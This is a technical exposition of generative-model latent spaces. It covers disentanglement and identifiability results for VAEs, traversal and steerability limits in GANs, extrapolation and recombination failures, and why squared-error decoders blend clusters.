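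Locatello and colleagues tested six methods in their 2018 study: these three, AnnealedVAE, and two versions of DIP-VAE. AnnealedVAE lets the amount of information in the latent space grow during training, in the hope that the encoder will learn one factor at a time. The DIP-VAE methods penalise differences between the aggregate posterior and a prior with independent coordinates. The study used seven sets of simple images with known factors, six regularisation strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. All of them had ten latent coordinates and the same network architecture.

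They then calculated six disentanglement scores for the models. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent. The other 41 per cent came from the random seed, which doesn't change the method or the data. In many cases, a model with a poor setting scored higher than one with a good setting because of its seed.

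This would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried the reconstruction error, the KL term, the lower bound on log p(x) and the total correlation, but none reliably picked out the disentangled models. They also chose settings using a dataset with known factors and compared them with randomly chosen settings. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random one in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the score was also different.

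They also found that stronger regularisation generally made the sampled latent points less correlated across coordinates but made the centres of the encoder's clouds more correlated. This problem affects traversals directly, because researchers usually use the centre to represent an image and often start a traversal there.

The 2020 study extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same main conclusions. It also found that whether a model counts as disentangled can depend on the score used. These experiments are old and used small networks, mostly simple images and a range of settings fixed in advance. They don't show that every later method depends as much on luck, but the theorem still applies to any method that has only unlabelled data and no suitable inductive bias.

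### Why VAE coordinates often line up anyway

VAEs often produce clean traversals along single coordinates, which is surprising if nothing in the data favours one rotation over another. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) trace this to a restriction on the encoder. They show that rotating the latent space leaves the VAE loss unchanged, provided that the encoder's clouds rotate too. But a standard encoder cannot rotate its clouds freely. It returns one spread σ per coordinate (its covariance matrix is diagonal), so it can stretch a cloud along the axes but not diagonally. They assume that people adopted this restriction mainly because it simplifies the calculations.

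To see why it favours some rotations, consider what the encoder's noise does to the output. For small noise, the average squared error that it adds is

‖c₁‖²σ₁² + ‖c₂‖²σ₂² + …

where cⱼ is the Jacobian's column for coordinate j and ‖cⱼ‖ is its length. Smaller spreads would reduce this error, but the KL term penalises them. Rolínek and colleagues treat the KL term as a fixed budget of precision, which for two coordinates fixes the product σ₁σ₂. The best strategy is to be precise in the coordinate that affects the output most and careless in the other one.

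Their example is a linear decoder that turns (x, y) into (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). The squared lengths of its columns are 50 and 3, so the error is 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ². For a fixed product of the spreads σₓ and σᵧ, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5 times that product. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and more than doubles the smallest error, to 52.4 times the product. The two coordinates now have similar effects on the output, so the encoder can't be imprecise about either one without adding a large error.

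The best rotation is one that makes the columns perpendicular. The original decoder's columns are already almost perpendicular, and turning the axes by about 5 degrees would lower the error slightly, from 24.5 to 23.2. Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version of this result for nonlinear decoders. At every optimum of their simplified problem, the columns are perpendicular at each encoded training item. The proof assumes that each coordinate either carries only noise or has a small spread. In their experiments, the approximation based on this assumption stayed within 3 per cent of the true KL term for at least 90 per cent of training.

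They tested the explanation by giving a β-VAE an encoder with a full covariance matrix, which can produce clouds at any angle. The table compares this model with five others. The distance measures how far the decoder's columns are from perpendicular, so lower is better. The disentanglement score runs from 0 to 1.

| model | score on dSprites | distance on dSprites | distance on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
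| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 | – |
| ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| autoencoder without noise or KL term | 0.09 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| β-VAE with full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 | – |
| VAE with full covariance | – | – | 1.93 |
| random decoder | – | 1.86 | 2.11 |

With a full covariance matrix, the β-VAE lost most of its advantage over a plain autoencoder. This is strong evidence that the alignment comes mainly from the diagonal encoder. But the ordinary VAE's alignment on MNIST is far from perfect, since its distance is closer to the random decoder's than to zero.

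The diagonal encoder also affects how clusters lie in latent space. In the earlier example with 0s and 1s, the clusters were centred at z₁ = ±0.96, with a spread of 0.28 in z₁ and 1 in z₂. If we treat each cluster as the encoder's distribution for every image of that digit, the KL term is 1.27 per image, all of it from z₁. Suppose the two centres lie on a diagonal instead, with the variance of each coordinate still 1 and the digits equally easy to tell apart. The centres are then at (−0.92, −0.92) and (0.92, 0.92), and the spread has to be 0.38 in both coordinates. Each coordinate contributes 0.96, for a total of 1.93. The KL term is higher because the encoder now needs a small spread in both coordinates to separate the two digits.

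### Alignment with an axis is not alignment with a meaning

The axes that the encoder favours depend on how strongly each direction changes the pixels, which may have little to do with what caused the change. Suppose the Jacobian columns for size and colour are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 1. The product of the lengths is 3. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both lengths √5 and raises the product to 5, so a VAE would tend to separate size from colour. But if both columns have length 2, the product is 4 at every angle, and u and v are as good as s and c. If the columns aren't perpendicular, the favoured axes are mixtures of size and colour.

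Horizontal and vertical position are a likely case of equal lengths, because moving a shape one pixel to the right changes about as many pixels as moving it one pixel down. A VAE could then use two diagonal movements as its coordinates instead. A cause that barely changes the image may not get a coordinate, as happened with the rotating cube.

Kalinin likewise concludes that the encoder's covariance can align clusters with the latent axes, but that this alignment alone doesn't show that the model has separated physical factors. This matters in microscopy, the field that motivates his analysis, because researchers hope to use latent coordinates to describe physical properties such as orientation or composition.

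### Adding information about the data

One response is to give the model more than unlabelled examples. Aux-VAE, for instance, received the known radius of each simulated galaxy, though the extra information doesn't have to be the factor itself.

Suppose the apples come from two orchards and each picture is labelled with its orchard. Colour has variance 1 in both orchards, while size has variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. If we rotate by 45 degrees, u and v are independent in the first orchard, but in the second their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 and their correlation is −0.6. A model that requires independent coordinates within each orchard therefore rules out this rotation.

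This works only if someone recorded which orchard each sample came from, size and colour are independent within each orchard, and the orchards differ in a way that lets the test detect the rotation. If both variances had risen to 4 in the second orchard, u and v would have stayed independent and the rotation would have passed the test. The example also rules out only rotations. A nonlinear decoder allows many other ways to mix the coordinates, and excluding those takes stronger conditions.

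Results of this kind come from independent component analysis (ICA), which can recover independent sources from a linear, invertible mixture, up to their order and scale, if at most one source is Gaussian. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) explains that this guarantee does not hold for nonlinear mixtures unless one adds auxiliary variables or restricts the decoder. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) traces the study of identifiability in deep generative models to 2020, when Khemakhem and colleagues noticed a connection between VAEs and ICA.

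*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses a result that requires sudden jumps in the density of the factors, but doesn't require labels or independent factors. For example, if a sorting machine removes most apples below 60 mm, whatever their colour, the density jumps at 60 mm for both green and red apples. A smooth, invertible decoder may bend the line where this jump occurs, but it can't remove the jump, so a method can look for coordinates in which all such lines run parallel to the axes.

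This recovers only which side of a jump each apple is on, not its exact size. It also doesn't determine the order of the coordinates or which end of each one is "high". The theory also requires each factor to have a jump at a fixed value regardless of the other factors. It is hard to check whether real photographs have such jumps, because a finite sample gives only a smoothed estimate of the density. Barin Pacela and colleagues built a method called Cliff that looks for steep slopes in this estimate, and they report that it beat the other methods on all their disentanglement benchmarks.

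### Identifying distances or local factors

Another reply is to look for properties that stay the same when the coordinates change, rather than trying to identify the coordinates themselves. Syrota and colleagues use distances. They measure a path in latent space by the length of the path its outputs trace, and define the distance between two latent points as the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic. Two apples have different coordinates under the decoders f and g but are the same distance apart, just as two towns are on maps with different grids.

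The proof assumes a smooth decoder and a closed, bounded latent space. Different latent points have to produce different outputs, and every direction in latent space has to change the output at every point. All the decoders being compared also have to be able to produce the same set of outputs. An ordinary VAE need not meet these conditions, and a collapsed coordinate violates two of them because moving along it does not change the output.

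Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models with different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. One set of models used three classes of MNIST digits and a decoder that met all the assumptions, while the other used CelebA faces and an ordinary decoder that might give the same output for different latent points. In both sets, geodesic distances varied less between models, relative to their average, than straight-line latent distances did.

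The significance test is oddly framed, since its null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less, and a p-value of 1.00 only means that the test couldn't reject it. But the t-statistics, −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces, clearly point to lower variation. The distances also depend on how differences between outputs are measured, and a distance in pixels may not match what a scientist cares about. Even if the distance between two apples were perfectly stable, we couldn't tell from it how much was due to size or colour.

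Cunningham's Riemannian ICA keeps separate factors but defines them only around one data item at a time. It needs a probability density for the data and a rule for measuring distances, which can come from a pretrained encoder. It then searches for shortest paths from the chosen item in directions along which the density splits into independent parts. ICA normally assumes an invertible map for the whole dataset, but this method needs one only near the chosen item.

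In practice, Riemannian ICA checks a weaker condition at the item itself. If s and c are independent, then log p(s, c) = log p(s) + log p(c), so the mixed second derivative of log p(s, c) is zero. The method solves an eigenvector problem to find directions in which all such mixed terms are zero, after a correction for curvature. SeFa does something similar with a generator's weights.

For the apples, the condition still can't identify size and colour unless the curvature of log p differs between them. If we measure distance as a straight line in the plane of s and c, log p(s, c) is −(s² + c²)/2 plus a constant. This curves equally in every direction, so its mixed second derivative is zero for u and v as well as for s and c. Cunningham tested the method on problems with known sources, densities and distances, and recovered the sources on several curved surfaces. With real photographs, one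 would have to estimate the density first. Because the factors are local, the directions found for one photograph may not apply to another.

### Asking people to operate the latent coordinates

None of these results shows whether a person can understand the coordinates. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving people a slider for each latent coordinate. Participants had to move the sliders until a starting image matched a target image closely enough. They could skip a problem after 30 seconds of active effort.

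The main test used two datasets with five known factors each: dSprites and Sinelines, which contains curves that combine a straight line with a sine wave. For each dataset, fifteen people recruited online operated a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model built so that its coordinates were the true factors. They worked on five problems per model, each of which required 90 per cent agreement with the target.

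The next table compares their results with two scores that require knowing the true factors. DCI is high if each coordinate helps predict only one factor. The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) is high if, for each factor, one coordinate is much more informative about it than any other. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 7.

| data and model | DCI | MIG | problems solved | difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
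| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

Within each dataset, all four measures rank the models in the same order, which suggests that DCI and MIG capture something that matters to users. But the two VAEs have the same DCI, and people found one much harder than the other. Interviews in a small pilot study suggest why. On Sinelines, a participant quickly found one slider for slope and another for vertical position, but on dSprites, a participant found two sliders that moved the shape diagonally. A VAE could produce this kind of mixture when horizontal and vertical movements affect the pixels equally.

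Ross and colleagues also asked other participants to judge whether one coordinate of an image was low, medium or high, using either traversals or example images as a guide. With either guide, scores did not differ significantly between the autoencoder and the true factors after correction for the large number of statistical tests. On Sinelines, participants given example images scored higher on the autoencoder (81 per cent) than on the true factors (65 per cent).

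The interviews again help to explain this, because participants matched images by eye without working out what the coordinate did. Some true factors, such as rotation, were also hard to judge this way, since a rotation of almost 360 degrees looks the same as no rotation. With 15 people per condition, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives little reason to trust that people can tell separated coordinates from mixed ones by looking at a strip of images.

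Success with the sliders doesn't prove that they match the true factors either. Someone with sliders for u and v could learn that one makes the apple larger and redder while the other makes it smaller and redder, and could then reach any target. The test measures whether people can learn to use the coordinates. Researchers can run it even when they don't know the true factors and so can't compute DCI or MIG.

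Ross and colleagues used it this way on MNIST, with 15 people for each model and a lower threshold of 75 per cent agreement. With five latent coordinates, people solved 38 per cent of the problems on the autoencoder, 40 per cent on the VAE and 62 per cent on β-TCVAE. They did best, at 73 per cent, on a version of β-TCVAE trained with digit labels, which had a separate control for choosing the digit. Ten other participants, who described the coordinates as they worked, gave that control nearly identical names, such as "digit" and "number", but their names for one coordinate of the β-TCVAE trained without labels included "thickness", "0-1" and "2-0".

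The models that were easier to use reproduced the digits less accurately. The mean squared error was 15.5 for the autoencoder, 25.4 for β-TCVAE and 20.8 for the version with labels. A model that can produce fewer distinct images might be easier to use because people have fewer images to search through, but the version with labels was both more accurate and easier to use than the one without. The results may understate how hard the worst models were to use, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven MNIST problems. For an autoencoder with ten coordinates, only 42 per cent of participants remained.

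## How far can a direction be followed before its effect changes?

A latent direction that changes only one attribute near the starting point may stop doing so further along. The traversal may leave the range of the training data or reach a combination of attributes that the data lacked. The model may also have encoded two factors in one coordinate, so that the effect reverses partway.

### Zooming until the image stops changing

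Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured how far BigGAN could zoom, shift and recolour its images. They took a generated image G(z), edited it with ordinary image processing, and searched for a vector w that brought G(z + αw) as close as possible to the edited image, where α sets the size of the edit. They used 20,000 latent points and the same w for every image class.

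They ran an object detector on the new images and measured the main object's size and position from the area and centre of the box around it. To measure colour, they sampled 100 pixels per image.

Jahanian and colleagues found two kinds of failure at large values of α, which sets how far to move along a direction. When they zoomed in on a Persian cat, it grew to a certain size and then stopped. Similarly, a daisy moved up and down but never left the frame. When they zoomed out, the images became unrealistic. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images. Quality fell sharply for vertical shifts beyond 150 pixels and also fell for zooms beyond a factor of eight.

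Part of this limit may come from the search, because the zoom direction was fitted only to enlargements and reductions of up to four times. A curved path, with each step computed by a small network from the current latent point, came closer to the intended zoom, but the images looked less realistic.

Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs set the limit. The same direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, and almost all fire engines in photographs are red. To test this idea, they sampled 100 classes for each kind of edit and generated 200 images per class at each end of the traversal. They then compared the distance between the two group averages with the standard deviation of the same attribute in the training photographs of that class. Laptops, which appear in many sizes, allowed a wide range of zoom, while robins allowed little. The correlations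 across classes were:

| | brightness | horizontal shift | vertical shift | zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight path | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| curved path | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All the trends were statistically significant, but the highest correlation accounts for only about 36 per cent of the variation between classes (0.60² = 0.36), and the lowest for about 8 per cent. Variety in the training data matters, but it is a poor predictor of how far a direction can shift a particular class.

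A second experiment by Jahanian and colleagues gives better evidence of cause and effect because it changed the training data. They trained DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, on MNIST digits with and without edited copies of the images. With the copies, traversals came closer to their targets and the digits stayed intact over a longer range. Training the generator and the direction together brought traversals even closer to their targets. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, none of these methods produced realistic edits.

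The limits also depend on the architecture. Moving through StyleGAN's W space produced green faces, although the training set had none. StyleGAN could apply a familiar colour to an object that never had that colour in training, whereas changing the colour in BigGAN tended to change the content too, for example by making a volcano erupt.

### Far beyond the data

Most of what is known about neural networks far from their training data comes from networks that predict numbers or labels. Many of them use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU network is therefore made of linear pieces. Suppose a small one has learned to approximate z² from examples between 0 and 3:

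f(z) = ReLU(z) + 2·ReLU(z − 1) + 2·ReLU(z − 2)

This gives the exact values 0, 1, 4 and 9 at z = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Beyond z = 2, however, the slope stays at 5, so at z = 10 the output is 44 instead of 100.

Any ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this can happen soon after the line leaves the data. They proved that the network's slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared error, in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the data with R² above 0.99.

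A network's straight-line extrapolation may be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions extrapolated badly. Networks trained on a linear function could extrapolate it, but only if the training data extended in all directions from the origin.

If a ReLU decoder became linear, its Jacobian would stop changing and each further step would add the same pattern to the image. Many image decoders end with a function that keeps every pixel value within a fixed range, so far enough out, most pixels would become pure black or pure white.

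Other activation functions can behave differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh activations extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. The behaviour of a single unit is also a poor guide to that of the whole network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a network using GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, whose output grew without limit on both sides, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side and becomes linear on the other.

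Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction available without using the input, which for squared error is the average of the training outputs. They observed this on eight datasets with convolutional networks and transformers, but not with adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network.

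In one example, a network predicted the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes. A correct choice earned 1, a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. Choosing any class without seeing the image has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As Kang and colleagues added noise to the images, the predictions approached −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the network was not simply shrinking all its outputs towards zero.

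A layer computes Wh + b, where h is the list of activations from the previous layer, W contains the weights and b is a fixed bias. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, mostly those that matter for the training data. Activations from an unfamiliar input tend to lie outside those directions, so Wh is small and b largely determines the layer's output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinking of Wh in the later layers. They also found that the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

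The linear growth described by Xu and colleagues occurs along a ray on which the input grows without limit, while Kang and colleagues' theory of reversion to a constant covers only inputs of length at most 1. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input exactly doubles the output, so even a weak response becomes large if the ray is long enough. Linear growth is therefore more relevant to a very long traversal, and reversion to a constant is more relevant to a latent point in an unusual place but at an ordinary distance from the origin. However, Kang and colleagues studied only high-dimensional inputs, and a latent space may have just two coordinates.

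Neither study tested a decoder. If the second result carried over to a decoder trained with squared error, unfamiliar latent points would decode to something like the average training image. Jahanian and colleagues found that images of the same class became more alike towards the ends of a traversal, but this doesn't show reversion to an average, because the latent points themselves become more alike relative to their length as α grows and αw dominates z. If the decoder first rescales every latent point to a fixed length, all starting points eventually give the same image, which need not be an average.

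### Combinations missing from the training data

A traversal can also fail when every factor stays within its training range. Suppose a training set contains squares on the left and hearts on both sides, but no squares on the right. Moving a square to the right along the coordinate for horizontal position then gives the decoder a combination that is missing from the training set, even though the set includes both squares and shapes on the right.

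Researchers hoped that disentanglement would solve this problem. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued that a model that has learned the separate factors should be able to recombine them in ways it has never seen. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with three kinds of missing data:

- In recombination to element, one combination of all the factors is missing, such as a heart of one particular size, angle and position.
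- In recombination to range, every combination of certain values of some factors is missing, such as all squares on the right, whatever their size and angle.
- In extrapolation, part of one factor's range is missing altogether, such as every shape on the right.

VAEs with highly disentangled coordinates passed the first test but failed at recombination to range. Extrapolation is harder still. In a similar experiment in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, a VAE with perfectly disentangled factors always reconstructed objects in new colours using colours from its training set.

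Such a failure could come from the encoder, if it puts the new image in the wrong place, or from the decoder, if it can't draw the right image from the right place. Montero and colleagues tested the decoder alone by giving it the true factor values as its latent coordinates. It still failed, so a decoder can fail at recombination even when its input is perfectly disentangled. A follow-up paper, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), examined where the encoder placed the missing combinations. When models failed, their encoders had also misplaced these images in latent space.

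The follow-up used a training task designed to encourage disentanglement. A model received two images and an instruction to copy one property from the second image to the first. The simplest version replaced one latent coordinate of the first image with the matching coordinate of the second and decoded the result. The models in the next table are Wasserstein autoencoders, which push the aggregate posterior towards the prior but, unlike a VAE, don't push each image's posterior towards it. The errors come from the supplementary material for *Lost in Latent Space* and are comparable only within a dataset. The disentanglement score is DCI.

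| dataset | missing combination | training error | test error | disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | squares on the right | 2.0 | 45.1 | 0.98 |
| 3DShapes | pill shapes in blue or purple | 7.5 | 224.2 | 0.97 |
| 3DShapes | certain floor colours with certain wall colours | 5.9 | 32.9 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | cylinders with the robot arm turned past halfway | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| MPI3D | cylinders or spheres with a salmon background | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.97 |

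The disentanglement scores are all high, but the test errors vary widely. In both 3DShapes and MPI3D, the error is smaller for factors that affect mostly separate parts of the image, such as the floor and the wall. In another version, where the model learned how to combine the coordinates, the error for floors and walls rose only from 5.1 to 6.4, while the error for pills still rose from 5.9 to 214.4. The study trained one model for each setting, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two versions is due to the random seed.

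Some models have recombined factors successfully. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) describes a decoder that copies the latent point to every pixel and appends the pixel's coordinates. The model learned from pictures of circles in all positions except a patch in the middle, and it handled the missing patch almost perfectly. Montero, Bowers and colleagues repeated this test and also tried leaving out the top right corner. For the middle patch, the error rose from 116 in training to 158. For the corner, it rose from 114 to 4,313, although the model had seen every horizontal and vertical position separately. The middle patch has training examples on all sides, so the model can interpolate across it. When the dataset included squares and triangles but left only triangles out of the middle, the error roughly doubled, from 130 to 268.

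*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) also reports a success. In one of its examples, foot size and body height are strongly correlated, so large feet on a short body are unusual. A model that had separated the uncorrelated factors well encoded such unseen combinations in sensible places, and traversing its other factors from there gave the expected images. However, *Lost in Latent Space* recounts a study by Schott and colleagues, who tested 17 learning approaches and found moderate success on some artificial datasets but much less on realistic ones.

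### When recombination must work

A decoder can be certain to recombine factors correctly if its structure matches the way the factors produce the image. Suppose a picture is the sum of one part that depends on the floor colour a and another that depends on the wall colour b, so that f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). Then

f(a₂, b₂) = f(a₂, b₁) + f(a₁, b₂) − f(a₁, b₁)

and three pictures determine the fourth. If a decoder has this additive form and reproduces those three pictures, it has to draw the fourth correctly as well.

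The additive formula fails for the shape and colour of a single object, because both affect the same pixels. A pixel that a square covers and a heart doesn't has the value 0 for both a pale and a dark heart, but might be 0.3 for a pale square and 0.9 for a dark one. From the two hearts and the pale square, the formula predicts 0 + 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for the dark square instead of 0.9. This may be why the missing pills were so much harder than the missing floors and walls.

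*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) develops this idea for scenes with several objects, in which each object has its own group of latent coordinates, called a slot. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Each pixel belongs to at most one object, and the decoder draws every slot separately and adds the results.
- The training data covers every state of each individual object, though not every combination of objects.
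- The encoder correctly recovers the slots of new combinations. To encourage this, training can mix slots from different images, decode them, and penalise the encoder if it doesn't return the same slots.

Objects that hide one another violate the first condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover the missing blue pills, because in that case the training data lacks a state of a single object rather than a combination of objects.

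An ordinary decoder has no such structure, and later work suggests that it mixes separate factors together again. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) uses the Jacobian to follow the factors through a standard convolutional decoder. The factors became more mixed from layer to layer, even when the latent coordinates were fully disentangled. Forcing the network to render the factors separately in pixel space let it produce new combinations of them after relatively little training data, where disentangled coordinates alone had failed.

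### When one coordinate carries two factors

The effect of a direction can reverse even in a well-covered part of latent space. If the data has more independent factors than the latent space has coordinates, the model has to discard some factors or make them share a coordinate. One way for factors to share a coordinate is folding. Suppose one coordinate has to describe both the size and the colour of apples. Along its first stretch, or strand, green apples grow from small to large. The colour then shifts towards red, and along the next strand the apples shrink again. A short traversal within one strand would suggest that the coordinate controls only size.

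Kalinin estimates how many strands a VAE should use. He measures the strength of the added factor, here colour, by A = w²/(2βσₓ²), where w² is the variance it contributes to the data. For N strands, the part of the loss that depends on N is approximately

A/N² + ln N

The first term is the remaining error in colour, which falls as 1/N² because more strands represent colour in finer steps. The second term, ln N, is the increase in the KL term. Each strand has to fit the full range of sizes into 1/N of the length, so the encoder has to place each apple N times as precisely. Setting the derivative to zero gives N = √(2A), where A is the strength of the added factor.

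For A = 8, the formula gives four strands. The loss is 8.00 with one strand, 2.69 with two, 1.99 with three, 1.89 with four and 1.93 with five. When Kalinin optimised the idealised model directly, he got three strands at A = 4, four at A = 8 and six at A = 16, close to the predicted 2.8, 4 and 5.7. The derivation assumes that both factors are uniformly distributed and that the encoder's clouds are narrow compared with a strand.

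Trained networks usually didn't fold in this way. Kalinin generated data with three independent factors and trained VAEs with two latent coordinates on it, starting from random weights. The networks represented two factors consistently but mostly suppressed the third or mixed it weakly with the others. Kalinin didn't establish the cause, but the idealised model has several local minima, so training may settle in one before it reaches the good folded solution that the square-root rule describes.

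Folding may still give a lower loss when the latent space is large enough to make it unnecessary. In an idealised calculation with three classes that share one continuous factor, the folded layout had a lower loss than one with separate coordinates for class and factor, even with three coordinates available. Folding stores the class along a coordinate that the encoder already has to specify precisely, which adds less to the loss than specifying another coordinate.

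Trained networks encode some other factors, such as rotation, as closed curves. Kalinin trained two-dimensional VAEs on digits rotated by random angles. For the digits 0, 1 and 8, which look similar upside down, the encoded images formed a ring, and rotating the digit through one full turn went round the ring twice. Images 180 degrees apart were therefore close together, at average distances of 0.17 to 0.67, while images 90 degrees apart were on opposite sides of the ring, 2.7 to 2.8 apart. A straight traversal across the ring starts with a digit at one angle, passes through a blurred average of all angles at the centre, and ends with the digit turned by 90 degrees.

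## What does a decoder produce between two clusters of training data?

A decoder trained with squared error tends to produce a blend of the two clusters at latent points between them. Such a point could have come from either cluster during training, and the average of the possible images has the lowest expected error. Other training losses can lead to an abrupt switch from one cluster to the other, and some datasets contain real items that belong between the clusters.

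### Why squared error leads to an average

Because the encoder adds noise, images of different digits can land on almost the same latent point. Suppose 70 per cent of the training draws near a point z come from an image of a 1 and 30 per cent from an image of a 0. A certain pixel is 0 in the first image and 1 in the second. The decoder receives only z, so it has to give the pixel the same value in both cases. An output of 0 has an average squared error of 0.30, and an output of 1 has 0.70. An output of 0.3, the weighted average of the two pixel values, has an error of only 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

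No other value does better. For any output c, the average squared error is the variance of the pixel plus (mean − c)², and only the second part depends on c. The same argument applies to every pixel, so the best image at z is

f*(z) = Σ q(z|xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ q(z|xᵢ)

where both sums run over the training images. Each image counts in proportion to the density of its encoder cloud at z. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models*, proved this, and also that the error left over at z is the sum of the pixel variances. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same formula and calls this averaging a fundamental reason why VAE images are blurry.

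The formula describes the best possible decoder for a given encoder. A real network may not reach it, but trained VAEs seem to behave roughly this way. Zhao and colleagues trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on MNIST. For each latent point, they estimated the variance among the images that could have produced it. The decoder's digits were fuzzy where this variance was high and mostly clear where it was low.

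*Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) measured how much less reconstructions vary than the originals. If every reconstruction were the exact average, this missing variance would equal the mean squared error, and the two were close across a large variety of architectures and datasets. The match doesn't identify the cause of the averaging, which could be encoder noise or a latent space with too few dimensions.

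Another explanation for the blur is that maximum likelihood penalizes unrealistic outputs only lightly, which lets the model spread its probability too widely. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) similarly argues that the model's distribution has a larger variance than the data and therefore includes blurry images. Zhao and colleagues doubt that maximum likelihood itself is the cause, citing adversarial training experiments in which replacing it with other measures of fit made no major difference.

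They also built a VAE that generates an image in several steps. At each step, the decoder receives its previous output and a new latent point, so fewer training images are consistent with its input and their average is sharper. This model produced sharp images of bedrooms when trained with squared pixel error, which suggests that squared error causes blur only when different images share a latent point.

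### A worked example with two clusters

Take two equally common prototype images and measure both from their midpoint, so that one is +a and the other −a. The encoder turns them into Gaussian clouds centred at +m and −m on a single latent coordinate, each with spread s. The probability that a latent point z came from +a is

r(z) = exp(−(z − m)²/2s²) / [exp(−(z − m)²/2s²) + exp(−(z + m)²/2s²)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mz/s²))

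The best output is r(z) · a + (1 − r(z)) · (−a), which simplifies to

f*(z) = a · tanh(mz/s²)

Kalinin bases his account of latent space on this formula in a single-author preprint not yet submitted to a journal. With s² = 1/9 and m² = 8/9, the centres are at ±0.94 and the spread is 0.33, slightly wider than in the earlier example with 0s and 1s, and m² + s² is again 1.

| z | share of +a in the output | share of −a |
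|---|---|---|
| −0.94 | 0% | 100% |
| −0.13 | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.13 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.94 | 100% | 0% |

Kalinin defines the transition region as the band in which neither class reaches 90 per cent. Here it runs from −0.13 to 0.13, or 14 per cent of the path between the centres. At z = 0, the output changes eight times as fast as it would if the blend changed evenly along the whole path. In a strip of 13 evenly spaced images, only the middle one would fall in the band, so the strip would show six images of one prototype, one blend and six images of the other, with hardly any sign that the change is continuous.

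### What this means for generation

The prior puts 10.3 per cent of its probability in this band, so about one in ten newly generated images is a blend in which each prototype contributes at least 10 per cent. During training, only 0.67 per cent of the encoded draws land there, about one-fifteenth of the prior's share.

This barely shows in the reconstruction error. A decoder that always outputs the average of the two prototypes has an error of ‖a‖², and the average error in the example is only 0.7 per cent of that. A tenth of the example model's new images look like nothing in the training set, even though it reproduces its training images almost perfectly.

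More training would not remove the blends, because they minimize the loss. It might bring them closer to the formula. A real decoder gets very few training examples in the band, so its output there also depends on how the network happens to interpolate between the clusters.

### How regularisation sets the width

The width of the transition region depends on how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread. Let k = m²/s², which is 8 in the worked example. Since m² + s² = 1 at the optimum, k determines both numbers. Up to a constant factor, Kalinin's loss is

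R · g(k) + ½ ln(1 + k), with R = ‖a‖²/(2βσₓ²)

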